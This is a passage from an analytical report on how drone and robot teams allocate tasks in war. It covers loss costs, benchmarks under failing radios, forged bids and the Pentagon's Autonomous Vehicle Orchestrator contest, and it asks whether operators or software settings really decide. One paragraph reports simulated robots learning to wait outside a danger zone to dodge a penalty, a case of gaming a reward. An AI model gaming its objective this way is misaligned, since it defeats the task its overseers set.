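Here v is the guard's speed, vₘₐₓ is its top speed and β is the strength of the guarding effect (a different β from the one in the altruism paper). The tests set β at 0.6, so one stationary guard cut the risk to 40% of its original level and two stationary guards cut it to 16%. The planner minimised the risk to all the robots plus a penalty for every second each robot took to arrive. It counted every robot's risk equally, as algorithmic altruism does when all the values are the same.

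Hu and colleagues proved that a robot facing one adversary alone should always drive at full speed. With two robots, the planner produced the tactic infantry call bounding overwatch. One robot stopped at the edge of the zone, where the risk was lowest, while the other crossed at full speed, and then they swapped roles. On a harder map with three robots and three adversaries, one robot stopped midway along the route while its teammates were in great danger. This raised its own risk but lowered the team's total. Once the other two reached safer positions, they guarded it in turn.

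With three robots and one adversary, the guards set off two seconds before the crossing robot was clear. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the time penalty, which counts for more in a larger team. The penalty therefore determined when the guards stopped covering the crossing robot, a decision a platoon leader would normally make.

The planner learned by trial and error in a simulator. At first, the robots learned to stop outside the danger zone and wait for the simulation to end, because entering the zone brought an immediate penalty. The researchers fixed this with an extra reward for moving forward, which they say leaves the best solution unchanged. The trained planner's overall score, where lower is better, was much lower than when each robot chose for itself: 5.8 against 9.9 on the simplest map, 8.2 against 20.2 on the second and 26.9 against 44.7 on the hardest. A conventional solver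 did equally well or slightly better on the first two maps but worse on the third, where it scored 30.3.

These results depend on guarding being as effective as the formula assumes. If β were really 0.3, a robot crossing behind one stationary guard would face 75% more risk than the planner calculated, and the plan might expose both robots for too little benefit.

### Sending spares

The fourth form of sacrifice is to send more robots than a task needs because some will probably fail. Schwartz and Tokekar (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Task Assignment in Failure-Prone and Adversarial Environments*, assume that one working robot is enough to finish a task. If each robot fails independently with probability p, the aim is to:

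maximise Σⱼ tⱼ (1 − p^xⱼ)

Here tⱼ is the value of task j and xⱼ is the number of robots sent to it. The problem is weapon-target assignment with identical weapons, where a failed robot corresponds to a missed shot. As in that problem, assigning robots one at a time, each to the task where it helps most, gives the best allocation.

In one example, three robots are available for three tasks worth 70, 30 and 10 points, and each robot has a 30% chance of failing. The best plan is to send two robots to the first task and one to the second, for an expected value of 84.7 points. Sending one robot to each task would give 77. The 10-point task therefore goes undone, even though there are enough robots to attempt all three.

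This depends on the assumed failure rate. If it were below one in seven, the best plan would send one robot to each task. Above about 65%, all three robots would go to the 70-point task. A maintenance officer who updated the failure rate after a week with many failures could cause the group to abandon a task without changing any of the priorities.

Schwartz and Tokekar also note that the best plan never leaves a robot unassigned, because the formula subtracts nothing for sending one. The third robot in their example adds 14.7 points and has a 30% chance of failing. Assuming a robot that fails is also lost, keeping this one in reserve at base would be better if the formula subtracted more than 49 points for a lost robot.

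The second half of the paper replaces chance with an intelligent attacker who knows the plan and the value of each task and can disable a fixed number of robots. With nine robots, an attacker who can disable three, and tasks worth 90, 65, 55, 30 and 15 points, the best plan sends 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 robots. The attacker does the most harm by disabling both robots on the 65-point task and the only one on the 30-point task, which leaves 160 of 255 points. The top task gets three robots because disabling all of them would use up the attack and remove only 90 points.

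Finding the best plan against such an attacker is NP-hard. Schwartz and Tokekar's faster method averaged more than 95% of the best result in 30,000 random cases and never fell below 70%. It clearly beat a method that treated the attacks as random failures. In war, the choice between the two models is partly an intelligence judgement about what the enemy knows and can do, and that choice determines how many robots go where.

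### From purchase price to loss cost

Because every drone has a price, designers may be tempted to use that price as its loss cost. Procurement officials already sort aircraft by price. Milonas, Knight and Hundman (2024), in *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, report that the word "attritable" first appeared in official US programme documents in 1999. A test report applied it to the Predator because each aircraft cost less than $3.5 million and its loss over enemy territory would not compromise sensitive technology.

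In the US Air Force's more recent scheme, an attritable aircraft can fly between 1 and 100 times and costs roughly $2–20 million. Legislation on drones that fly alongside crewed aircraft would cap prices at $3 million for "expendable" drones, $10 million for "attritable" ones and $25 million for "exquisite" ones. Milonas and colleagues say that attritable equipment is not meant to be lost, but that the commander may accept a higher rate of loss. The term therefore refers to both a price range and a decision about how much loss to accept on a particular mission. According to TWZ's *‘Affordable Mass’ Concept Driving Air Force’s New Advanced Drone Initiative*, the term's exact definition has always been somewhat in flux.

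Suppose an engineer enters prices in millions of dollars. In the altruism formula, an exquisite aircraft at its price cap would count 2.5 times as much as an attritable one, close to the ratio in the simulation. In the sector example, the software would send a $5 million drone but not a $15 million one. The engineer would have decided, perhaps without noticing, that searching the sector was worth $8 million. A $5,000 quadcopter would have a loss cost of 0.005 points, so the software would send it to certain destruction for almost any gain.

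A drone's purchase price, like an interceptor's, also leaves out the value of later uses. It stays the same even when only one drone with the right sensor is left and the next delivery is a month away.

A US Army accounting rule once set the penalty for losing a small drone too high. It listed the drones as nonexpendable property, so a crash could lead to a formal investigation and a deduction from the soldier's pay. An Army colonel told Breaking Defense (2025) that one model became known as "the flying FLIPL", after the initials of the investigation, and that soldiers never wanted to fly it. The outlet also reported that soldiers might put themselves at risk in combat zones to recover a drone and avoid the investigation.

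By contrast, the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth, called for small drones to be "cheap, rapidly replaceable, and categorized as consumable", as quoted by Breaking Defense. The Pentagon now plans to buy huge numbers of disposable drones alongside fewer expensive ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement*. Software would most need a value for each vehicle in a mixed force like this. If that value comes from a price list or a property category and no commander sees it, the choice of which vehicle to risk is a command decision embedded in the software.

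### Does losing a machine matter morally?

One objection is that none of this is a moral matter, because a drone has no crew and the alternative may be to send a soldier. On this view, a loss cost is like the price of fuel, and an engineer or an accountant can properly set it. This seems right about the machine itself. Simon and colleagues accept in a footnote that one uncrewed robot may bear much more risk than another, and that seems to wrong no one.

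But losing a drone can affect people, because it may leave fewer drones to protect them later. Suppose the 5-point drone in the first example could also search for wounded soldiers in the afternoon, a task worth 10 points that no other drone can do. Losing it in the morning then means a loss of 15 points. By the same formula it should stay at base, but a planner that scores only the morning's mission will send it.

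A drone that is shot down can also endanger people on the ground, because it falls with its battery or fuel and possibly a live warhead. The altruism formula gives a robot the same value everywhere on its route, so a crash in a school playground counts the same as one in an empty field.

Commanders may also start operations more readily when they risk losing only inexpensive drones. TWZ says commanders can send attritable aircraft "more freely into high-risk environments". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s drone policy changes expected to help soldiers fly through red tape* reports that the Army expects the new rules to make soldiers less hesitant to use small drones. This evidence concerns willingness to fly drones and doesn't show that armies will use force more often. Still, a commander who would have refused an operation because a pilot might die may approve it if only a drone could be lost.

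Setting a high loss cost for every drone would not solve the problem, because it would discourage commanders from sending a drone close to a building to see who is inside before deciding whether to attack. The Army's old property rule may have led soldiers to risk their lives for equipment. A commander might reasonably want a low loss cost for an unarmed drone checking for civilians and a much higher one for an armed drone over a town, even if both cost the same to buy.

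## A 2026 benchmark of allocation when communication fails

When a drone stops responding, its teammates usually can't tell whether an enemy has shot it down or it has just flown out of radio range. Most of the methods described so far assume that messages eventually arrive. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, published in September 2026 by James Lott and Vahraz Honary of the University of San Diego, compares six methods when many messages never arrive.

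In their simulation, four robots had to visit ten targets on a grid. Two of the methods were auctions, CBAA (one task per robot) and asynchronous CBBA. The other four were:

- **PI** (performance impact): a task goes to the robot whose route it lengthens least. A robot that loses a task drops only that one.
- **HIPC** (hybrid information and plan consensus): each robot predicts what its teammates will do, plans for them as well as for itself, and exchanges plans to correct wrong predictions.
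- **DMCHBA** (a distributed Hungarian method): every robot solves the whole team's assignment problem and does its own part of the answer. It sends no bids.
- **DGA** (decentralised genetic algorithm): each robot improves a collection of team plans by mixing and altering them, and shares good ones.

Lott and Honary tested perfect communication and three kinds of failure, in which messages disappeared at random, in bursts, or more often as the distance between robots grew. Each kind of failure had eight levels of severity, which made 25 conditions including perfect communication. Every condition used the same 500 target layouts. PI, HIPC and DGA ran twice, once set to shorten the longest trip and once to reduce total travel, which brought the total to 112,500 runs.

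A separate test checked whether the robots could agree on a complete plan before moving. A plan counted as stable if it gave every target to exactly one robot and then stayed the same over a series of checks. The test excluded CBAA because its robots plan only one task ahead.

| Method | Longest trip (steps) | Total travel (steps) | Stable plans out of 100, no loss | Stable plans out of 100, 50% random loss | Computing time for a plan, no loss |
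|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBAA | 26.0 | 96.4 | – | – | – |
| Asynchronous CBBA | 26.9 | 95.7 | 98 | 9 | 87 ms |
| PI | 29.1 | 105.9 | 70 | 3 | 166 ms |
| HIPC | 25.1 | 67.0 | 100 | 100 | 53 ms |
| DMCHBA | 24.8 | 90.0 | 100 | 100 | 5 ms |
| DGA | 24.5 | 67.2 | 100 | 4 | 1,346 ms |

The travel figures are averages over the 24 conditions with some failure. The longest trip was shortest with DGA in 18 of them, but with HIPC and DMCHBA it was less than one step longer on average. HIPC and DGA had the two lowest figures for total travel in all 24 conditions, so the kind of failure made little difference to which methods did well. HIPC's longest trip also grew by the smallest percentage as each kind of failure got worse.

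Agreeing on a plan beforehand was much harder for some methods. At 50% loss, asynchronous CBBA found a complete plan in 35 of 100 attempts but kept it in only nine. DGA found a complete plan in five of 100. Its robots send whole plans in fragments, and the receiver can't use a plan until every fragment has arrived. These results fit an earlier finding in *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments* (Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge, 2020) that auctions which perform alike with perfect communication can deteriorate differently as communication worsens.

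DMCHBA's perfect score in the planning test depended on every robot knowing all the targets and starting positions. With the same information, the four robots did the same calculation and got the same answer without exchanging messages. A robot with the wrong position for a teammate could get a different answer, and the robots would not exchange bids that could expose the difference. Once the robots were moving and position reports went missing, DMCHBA's robots made about 1.7 repeat visits per mission, compared with about 1.35 for HIPC and DGA.

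DGA also needs much more computing time. Over a mission with perfect communication, it used 9.6 seconds on a laptop, compared with 25 milliseconds for DMCHBA and 14 milliseconds for CBAA. The simulation didn't make robots wait for their calculations, so DGA's travel figures don't include this delay. Asynchronous CBBA took about five minutes to plan 50 targets in advance, but only a quarter of a second over a whole mission in which its robots planned just two tasks ahead.

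Each mission continued until the robots had visited every target. The benchmark therefore measures wasted travel well, but it can't show when a group would abandon a task permanently. Collision-avoidance messages also always got through, which is unlikely under enemy jamming.

### Three drones and a dead teammate

A small example shows how a group can end up with both a duplicate and a gap. An enemy has shot down drone D. Drones A, B and C are out of range of one another, and each can hold one task. Their lists of winners are:

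| | Task X | Task Y |
|---|---|---|
| A's list | A, bid 8 | Nobody |
| B's list | B, bid 6 | Nobody |
| C's list | A, bid 8 | D, bid 9 |

Drones A and B are both flying to task X, and no drone is flying to task Y. Drone C is free, but its list shows both tasks as taken, so it stays where it is.

When the three come back into range, the message rules of asynchronous CBBA have the following effects:

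1. B receives A's higher bid on X, lists A as the winner and drops the task. A keeps X and puts a new time on its bid.
2. A and B receive C's entry for Y. Neither has a winner for that task, so they copy the entry.
3. B is now free and would score 7 on Y, but that doesn't beat D's bid of 9. C would score only 5. Neither bids.

The duplicate is gone, and all three drones hold the same conflict-free list. But the list assigns Y to a drone that no longer exists, and two working drones are idle. If B had taken Y before C's message arrived, B would have yielded it to D, because under the rules a drone yields to a third drone's higher bid without checking the bid's age.

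D could correct the entry if it were still flying. When a drone receives a message naming it as the winner of a task it doesn't hold, it sends out an empty bid with the current time, and the others clear the entry. A destroyed drone can't do this, and the published rules put no time limit on its claim. An engineer could add one by treating a drone as lost after, say, ten minutes of silence. The others would then clear D's entry, and B would win Y with its bid of 7. The drones would have to clear the entry at about the same time, because a drone with no winner listed would copy D's claim back from any drone that still had it.

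The length of that silence determines whether the group is more likely to duplicate a task or leave it undone. Suppose Y is worth 10 points and sending B subtracts 2. Sending B is worthwhile once the chance that D is lost exceeds 20%. If Y is a strike, and a second strike would do 20 points of harm to people who had come to help the wounded, the chance has to exceed about 73%, so a single time limit can't suit both cases.

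Avoiding duplicates can save a lot when no vehicles are lost. Ponda, Redding and colleagues (2010), in *Decentralized Planning for Complex Missions with Dynamic Communication Constraints*, tested three ways of handling a split network with three quadrotors and three ground vehicles:

| Who could bid on a task | Tasks completed | Fuel used |
|---|---|---|
| Every vehicle | 22 | 111 |
| Only the part of the group containing the nearest suitable vehicle, chosen again at each replan | 37 | 63 |
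| Only the part of the group containing the vehicle that first received the task | 34 | 72 |

Both restricted methods need a control centre that has the vehicles' locations. They also make a task depend on fewer vehicles. If an enemy destroys the only vehicle with information about a task, no other vehicle will take it over until the centre intervenes.

### Carrying on without the others

Plain CBBA works in rounds, so a drone with a slow radio can delay the rest. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011), in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*, describe a version without rounds. Each drone bids and processes messages on its own schedule, and mainly passes on new or disputed information. It can also drop its whole task list and start again when a task appears nearby, without making the others replan. In one test with eight drones and 35 tasks, most messages were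 sent within about a tenth of a second.

The drawback is that the whole group may never be in agreement at the same time. When a new task arrived every 50 milliseconds, messages hardly ever stopped. A drone therefore treats its plan as settled once it has received nothing relevant for a set time. This is reasonable when the radios work, but a drone with a broken radio also receives nothing, so it will treat its plan as settled and set off. Rantanen, Mastronarde and colleagues (2019), in *Decentralized Task Allocation in Lossy Networks*, found that the method assigned the same task to several agents under realistic network conditions.

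*CC-OPI*, by Liu Biao and Zhang Tong, presents a method meant for groups that are split most of the time. In its main simulation, ten drones delivered supplies to 30 places in an area ten kilometres square, with a radio range of 250 metres. Pairs of drones came into contact about 15 times per mission, typically for 12 seconds. The drones kept flying between contacts and renegotiated when they met.

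Each drone penalizes tasks far from its starting point, which keeps the drones roughly in separate territories even when they can't communicate. The penalty doesn't apply to an unclaimed task close to its deadline. A drone that is already serving a task, or is within about 50 metres of it, keeps the task whatever the others bid.

CC-OPI completed 79% of the tasks that drones could reach in time. CBBA completed 59% when the drones fixed their plan at the start, 71% when they kept renegotiating, and 82% with a fixed plan and perfect communication. CBBA's renegotiation was unstable because it lacked CC-OPI's protection for drones close to their tasks. Tasks changed hands a median of 660 times per mission, compared with 19 for CC-OPI. Losing half of all messages did not measurably change CC-OPI's completion rate, but it increased wasted travel by about a sixth.

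The trade-off is that CC-OPI is less efficient. About 45 of the 105 kilometres flown were wasted, and the drones made 55 broadcasts per completed task, compared with about four for CBBA with a fixed plan. The simulation assumed that every drone learned of each new task immediately, even when out of range, and that no drone broke down.

The completion rate also depended on when a task became urgent, which was initially 700 seconds before its deadline. Raising this threshold to 1,500 seconds, longer than any deadline in the test, cut the completion rate from about 80% to 74%, because every unclaimed task counted as urgent and the territories broke down. The threshold determines when a drone may leave its own area to help elsewhere, though a commander might regard it as a technical detail.

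### Planning so that the group stays connected

Other MIT work tries to prevent the split. Ponda, Huber and colleagues (2010), in *Avoid communication outages in decentralized planning*, proposed using spare vehicles as radio relays. The version of CBBA in Choi, Ponda and colleagues (2011), *Ensuring Network Connectivity for Decentralized Planning in Dynamic Environments*, is called CBBA with Relays. It works like this:

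1. The drones allocate the tasks with CBBA.
2. They use the resulting plan to predict which drones will be in contact when each task starts.
3. If a task would be out of contact, they create relay tasks to connect it and run CBBA again, so that drones with time to spare can bid on them.
4. If no drone takes a relay task, they delete it and forbid the drone that had won the distant task to bid on that task again.

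*Real-time dynamic planning to maintain network connectivity* (Kopeikin, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) describes flying three drones on observation tasks beyond the base station's range and reports better results than with plain CBBA.

A later version also checks whether the links can carry all the data. *Multi-UAV Network Control through Dynamic Task Allocation*, by Kopeikin, Ponda and colleagues, describes a planner that removes the lowest-value tasks at the ends of overloaded routes. The planner then uses relays to restore the tasks it can, starting with those that offer the most value per relay. Drones with little else to do therefore do most of the relaying, and the tasks that go undone are those the network can't support.

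In simulations with ten drones, a planner that considered only radio range attempted more tasks than one that planned for network capacity, but the network could support only 39% of the data transmission those tasks required. With the capacity planner, the network could support more than 98%. In outdoor flights with three quadrotors and a simulated network, headwinds made a drone late for its task three times. The drone started the task anyway, and the extra data overloaded the network.

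These tests counted an observation only while the network could carry its data to the base. This suits live video, but a drone that flew out of contact, took photographs and brought them home would score nothing. A commander might prefer late photographs to none. But a drone that stays in contact can still be recalled, which may matter more than the photographs if it is armed.

### Orders that reach half the group

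The methods above resolve disagreements about which drone has which task. If a commander changes a task's priority and only some drones receive the order, the drones also disagree about that task's value.

Suppose the commander halves a target's weight. Drone B receives the order, and its bid on the target falls from 10 to 5. Drone A misses the order and still bids 7. When the drones compare bids, A wins using the outdated weight and flies to the target, even though B was better placed, because bids don't include the weights used to calculate them. Engineers could attach a version number to the weights and make drones recalculate with the newest set, but the published rules compare only bids, times and drone numbers.

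A cancellation raises a similar problem, since drones that missed it will go on bidding for the task. CC-OPI has no message for cancelling a task, but its list of completed tasks could be used instead. Drones merge these lists whenever they meet and never remove anything. If the commander's software marked a cancelled task as completed, the cancellation would spread at every later contact. A commander who wanted to reinstate the task would have to enter it as a new one.

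Neither remedy helps a drone that stays out of contact. Somebody has to decide before launch whether it should carry on, wait or return. The drone carries on under asynchronous CBBA and CC-OPI and waits under DMR, while the Golden Horde bombs had a fail-safe location to fly to.

What a drone should do when it loses contact depends on its task. A drone searching for survivors should probably continue, whereas permission to strike could expire unless the commander renews it. An enemy could then stop the attack by jamming the radio, but if permission didn't expire, the commander might be unable to stop it at all. A single default that covers both tasks and that no commander has seen is a command decision embedded in the algorithm.

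A platoon leader who loses contact has more to guide their decisions than a drone does. They can act on the commander's intent, infer from the sound of fighting that the plan has changed, and refuse an order that is plainly unlawful. If two platoons meet with conflicting orders, their leaders can ask who gave each order and when. People still make mistakes when they are cut off. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, kept fighting in the Philippines until 1974 because he thought leaflets announcing the end of the war were an enemy trick. He stopped only when his former commander came to relieve him of duty.

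### False bids

Onoda's suspicion had some basis, since enemies do forge messages. Lott and Honary tested working robots with poor radio communication, but they didn't test false messages, revoked orders or the loss of a robot.

A faulty or captured drone can claim a task by overbidding and then fail to do it. D's old bid had the same effect by accident. A false report of completion could do more lasting damage in CC-OPI, because drones never remove a task from the completed list.

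In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease analysed how a group can reach agreement when some members may lie. They imagined generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. If traitors can misreport what others told them, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two thirds of the total. By this rule, a group needs at least four drones to cope with one traitor. Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit.

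But agreement alone doesn't solve the problem in an auction, because the loyal drones could all correctly agree that the captured drone made the highest bid. A signature shows which drone sent the bid, but not whether that drone can or will do the task, and a captured drone may still be able to sign. The others need separate evidence, such as the drone's position or its record on earlier tasks. Someone also has to decide how much evidence justifies excluding a drone, because a strict rule will exclude some loyal drones with bad radios.

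## The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, 2026

The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is a programme for software that would let one person direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. Like any armed force that buys allocation software, the Pentagon will have to decide which of the software's settings operators will see. Officials have described how the operator would give orders to the fleet, but they have disclosed very little about how the software would divide up the work.

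### The challenge

The programme began on 13 January 2026 as a contest with up to $100 million in prizes. Its organisers were the US Navy, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). The DIU's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) asks for a technology layer that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution".

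DAWG is essentially a new name for Replicator, an earlier Pentagon drive to buy thousands of small autonomous drones, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). Replicator missed its delivery target. Defense Daily's *DIU Announces Awardees For Replicator Command And Control, And Autonomous Teaming* reports that it also awarded software contracts to seven companies. But commanders still couldn't spare a soldier to operate each drone, which Defense One considers a larger problem than buying the drones.

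Companies had until 25 January to enter. The contest consists of increasingly difficult "sprints", and a company that fails one is out. Those that succeed can move straight to follow-on contracts. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), the stages should take about six months.

On 19 November the department announced that it had "advanced" the programme and would publish the results once the challenge was complete, so the contest had apparently overrun. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that Major Zack Laser's team leads the work. According to the announcement, companies developed and demonstrated software, but it gives no details of any demonstration, including how many vehicles one operator directed.

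It also doesn't name the units that would use the software. One candidate is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth unveiled on 30 September to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Neither announcement names the competitors, so most public information about them comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI are competing, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Anthropic submitted a proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Google's proposal was successful, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

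OpenAI joined as a partner of two selected companies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm or have any authority over targeting. Several defence officials want the same limit on generative AI in general, according to The Decoder. However, translating a command may include making some of the allocation decisions.

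### From an order to an assignment

Breaking Defense quotes several sample orders from the challenge guidance. One is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". The operator names the vehicles and the formation, which leaves the software little to allocate except each vehicle's place in it. Another order tells the vehicles to "hold position, conserve battery" and wait for further orders unless a threat crosses a certain line. To carry it out, the software may have to determine what counts as a threat, how many vehicles should respond and how much battery they may use.

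In *Team Players*, Strachan quotes a third sample order, which is to shadow a vessel at twenty kilometres and "avoid radar exposure". If the vessel sails somewhere the vehicles cannot do both, the software must either drop one or ask the operator. So the operator would assign particular vehicles in some orders and state a goal in others.

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, DAWG's director, wants people to command the fleet in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". Priorities may be the hardest of these to translate, because words usually give only a ranking and the software needs numerical weights.

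Suppose an operator with five drones says, "Watch the harbour and the bridge, but the harbour comes first." Each drone sent to a place notices half of what the drones already there would miss. The software gives the bridge a weight of 1 and has to choose a weight for the harbour:

| Weight of the harbour | Drones at the harbour | Drones at the bridge | Share of activity missed at the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
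| 1 to 4 | 3 | 2 | 25% |
| 4 to 16 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| Above 16 | 5 | 0 | 100% |

All three allocations are reasonable readings of "comes first". If a language model translates the phrase as a weight of 20, the bridge goes unwatched, even though the model was only translating. If the model passes on only the ranking, the planning software has to set the weight. Neither the department nor the companies have disclosed which part of the system would set it, or whether the operator would see it.

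Strachan warns that language models "tend to fill in gaps and make assumptions", and that small differences in phrasing could change what an order means. He argues that any delegation of authority should be clearly stated, limited and reversible, and that the software should not infer it.

The article opens with a fictional scene that includes this kind of delegation. A watch officer orders a pod of three underwater drones to strike an intruder without saying which one to use up, and Bravo-1 arms its warhead and destroys itself in the attack. The choice hardly matters if the drones are identical, but it would if Bravo-1 had the only working camera.

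### What is public about the settings

Donovan also said that the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". This is the closest either announcement comes to requiring the software to explain its choices. Neither describes what an explanation would contain or how the judges would test it. An operator might learn that a drone went to the harbour because it was the nearest one, without learning that the bridge was unwatched because of a weight in the algorithm.

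The guidance is more specific about lost communications. Breaking Defense quotes a requirement for realistic displays of "communications availability and autonomous behavior, preventing false assumptions of control". Such a display would be very useful if half a group had missed a change of priority, but it would have to show which orders each drone had last received as well as whether its radio was working.

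The human operator sets the constraints on what the fleet may do, according to NextGen Defense. AI Spectrum India reports that the software must choose actions from "platform playbooks" and keep logs for oversight and review. The Pentagon has not publicly said who writes these playbooks, a question that had already come up with Golden Horde. It has also not disclosed who sets the default priorities, whether the operator sees a list of the tasks left undone, or whether the logs include plans that the operator rejected.

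The allocation method is also undisclosed. The entrants could be using auctions, central planners or something else, and they may not all use the same method.

Another company, Scout AI, has disclosed slightly more about its similarly named Fury Orchestrator, which isn't necessarily an entry in the challenge. According to NextGen Defense, the product checks a mission plan, assigns a role to each vehicle and adjusts the tasks as the mission proceeds. It also tracks the mission's priorities and writes a report for the commander afterwards. The report could help the commander change the settings for the next mission, but it would come too late to affect the tasks the group left undone.

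### Five points on a tank

Two other systems from 2026 show how differently companies can divide the work between operator and software. Auterion, a drone software company, tested one on a farm in Maryland with five quadcopters and a Cold War British tank. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of an August article by Katrina Manson, describes the test. The operator looked at the tank through the lead drone's camera, marked five areas on the image, lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. The drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the side of the tank with chalk instead of explosives.

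The operator therefore decided to use all five drones on one tank. Weapon-target assignment software would have made that decision. The article doesn't specify who matched each drone to its area of the tank, but with five similar drones and one target, the matching probably made little difference.

In a test on 8 January, a lead drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks. Auterion told Breaking Defense that a single operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. There was one attack drone for each tank, so the software did not have to leave out any target. Neither of Auterion's tests therefore shows how its software would choose when targets outnumber drones.

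Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says a human commander currently always checks a target that the AI has found and selected before a drone may strike it. But checking targets one by one does not determine how many drones to send to each, or which targets to attack if there are too few drones. Meier also says the technology could already run the whole process without a person. He considers whether to use it that way a political decision that his company will stay out of.

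The defence company BAE Systems gives its software more of the work. In its *Stop operating drones. Start commanding swarms* (2026), the operator states the objective in speech or writing and the swarm determines how to achieve it. Each vehicle makes decisions locally and coordinates with the others, and if one drops out, the rest reorganise and continue.

BAE says this lets operators "focus on the mission, not the mechanics". But reorganising after a loss can change the mission. If eight drones are watching eight roads and the enemy shoots down three, the other five must leave some roads unwatched or visit each less often. An operator would probably want to know which roads are affected. BAE doesn't disclose whether its controller shows this, or how the swarm chooses.

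| | Orchestrator challenge | Auterion's tank demonstration | BAE's controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator gives | Named vehicles or a goal, depending on the order | Five points on one target | An objective |
| Who decides how many vehicles a task gets | Depends on the order | The operator | Apparently the software |
| How the software explains its choices | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
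| Whether the operator sees tasks left undone | Not disclosed | There was only one task | Not disclosed |
| Who sets the defaults | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The entries for Auterion and BAE rely largely on the companies' own statements about their products, although a journalist watched the tank demonstration. BAE says it has demonstrated coordinated behaviour across several air and ground systems, but also says that drone swarms are "a long way from being deployed in reality".

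### Is the operator at the centre?

The department argues that an orchestrator gives people more control. Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL and chief operating officer of Project Agincourt, said the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations", according to Newsroom America, which cited the department. He said it would reduce operators' workload, speed up their response and expand commanders' options.

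A good argument for this is that someone steering a drone by hand has little attention left for deciding whether it is doing the right job. If software does the steering, that person can think about priorities, and a commander can attempt operations that would otherwise need too many operators. The MIT experiment offers modest support, since operators who could combine goals were more aware of the mission, though they did not perform measurably better. An order given on the day is also likely to fit the situation better than a number an engineer entered two years earlier.

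The opposing argument is that an operator can be at the centre of the interface without making the important decisions. A more general order leaves more ranking and trading-off to the software. In the harbour and bridge example, the operator gave a priority, but the software still decided whether any drone would watch the bridge.

The challenge's aims may make this more likely. The software is meant for ordinary service members without special training, and some of them will lack the authority to rank a commander's targets and know little about how the software ranks them. It also has to adapt its plans without "freezing up and asking the human for new instructions", as Breaking Defense puts it. Asking users how much more the harbour matters would add to the workload that the department wants to cut, so a company hoping to reach the next sprint has a reason to let its software guess the answer.

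The department could reply that human subordinates guess too. A lieutenant who was told that the harbour comes first would have to decide how many scouts to leave at the bridge. But a captain who disagreed could ask the lieutenant why, and would remember the answer next time. To find out why an orchestrator made the same decision, the captain depends on what the software recorded.

### Evidence that would decide between them

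A log of the plans the software offered and the ones people rejected would show how much the operators were really deciding. A Pentagon official described one such rejection to Bloomberg, InternetUA's original source. It happened in Swarm Forge, a separate Pentagon contest in which Auterion is taking part. In a June test, drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and commanders refused when some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated area. The official thought the drones had fallen back on earlier training to recognise white Toyota pickups in a desert.

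The refusals show that human approval can catch a serious mistake. But a strict limit on the area should have excluded the pickups before anyone had to judge what they were. The official did not say how many proposals the commanders approved or how long they spent on each, which would help show how carefully they checked. If operators rarely reject a plan, the plans may be good or the operators may be approving everything. Testers could find out which by occasionally including a plan that breaks the orders.

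The log would also need to record each weight, who set it and when, and whether the commander saw it. If most missions ran on the manufacturer's values and no commander had looked at them, the opposing case would be largely right, however easy the software was to instruct. If commanders regularly changed the values, or reviewed them and kept them, the department's case would be much stronger.

Tests with changing priorities would show whether an order has the effect the commander intended. Before each test, commanders could write down which tasks they would give up. Operators would then give the orders, reverse the priorities halfway through and see whether the software dropped the tasks the commanders had chosen. They could also reword an order without changing its meaning, which should leave the assignment unchanged. Running the same planner with fixed weights would show how much the operator's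 control contributed. Cutting some radio links would show whether the displays kept people from wrongly assuming they had control.

The department has not said whether the results it plans to publish will include anything like this. Speed and workload figures alone would not be enough, because a drone group can finish quickly and with little operator effort even if it skipped the wrong task.

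## Directive 3000.09, the law of armed conflict and responsibility for the settings

A log of who set each weight will help only if someone has a duty to keep it, or at least to look at the weights. The main US policy on the design, testing and use of weapons with autonomous functions is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

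Most of the directive concerns engagements, which are uses of force against a target. It doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles. If six unarmed drones are searching sectors and relaying signals, the directive doesn't govern the weights used to allocate their tasks, even if what they find determines where artillery fires.

### What the directive covers

| Requirement in the 2023 text | How far it reaches the settings |
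|---|---|
| The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | It must be possible to judge, but nobody has to look at a particular weight |
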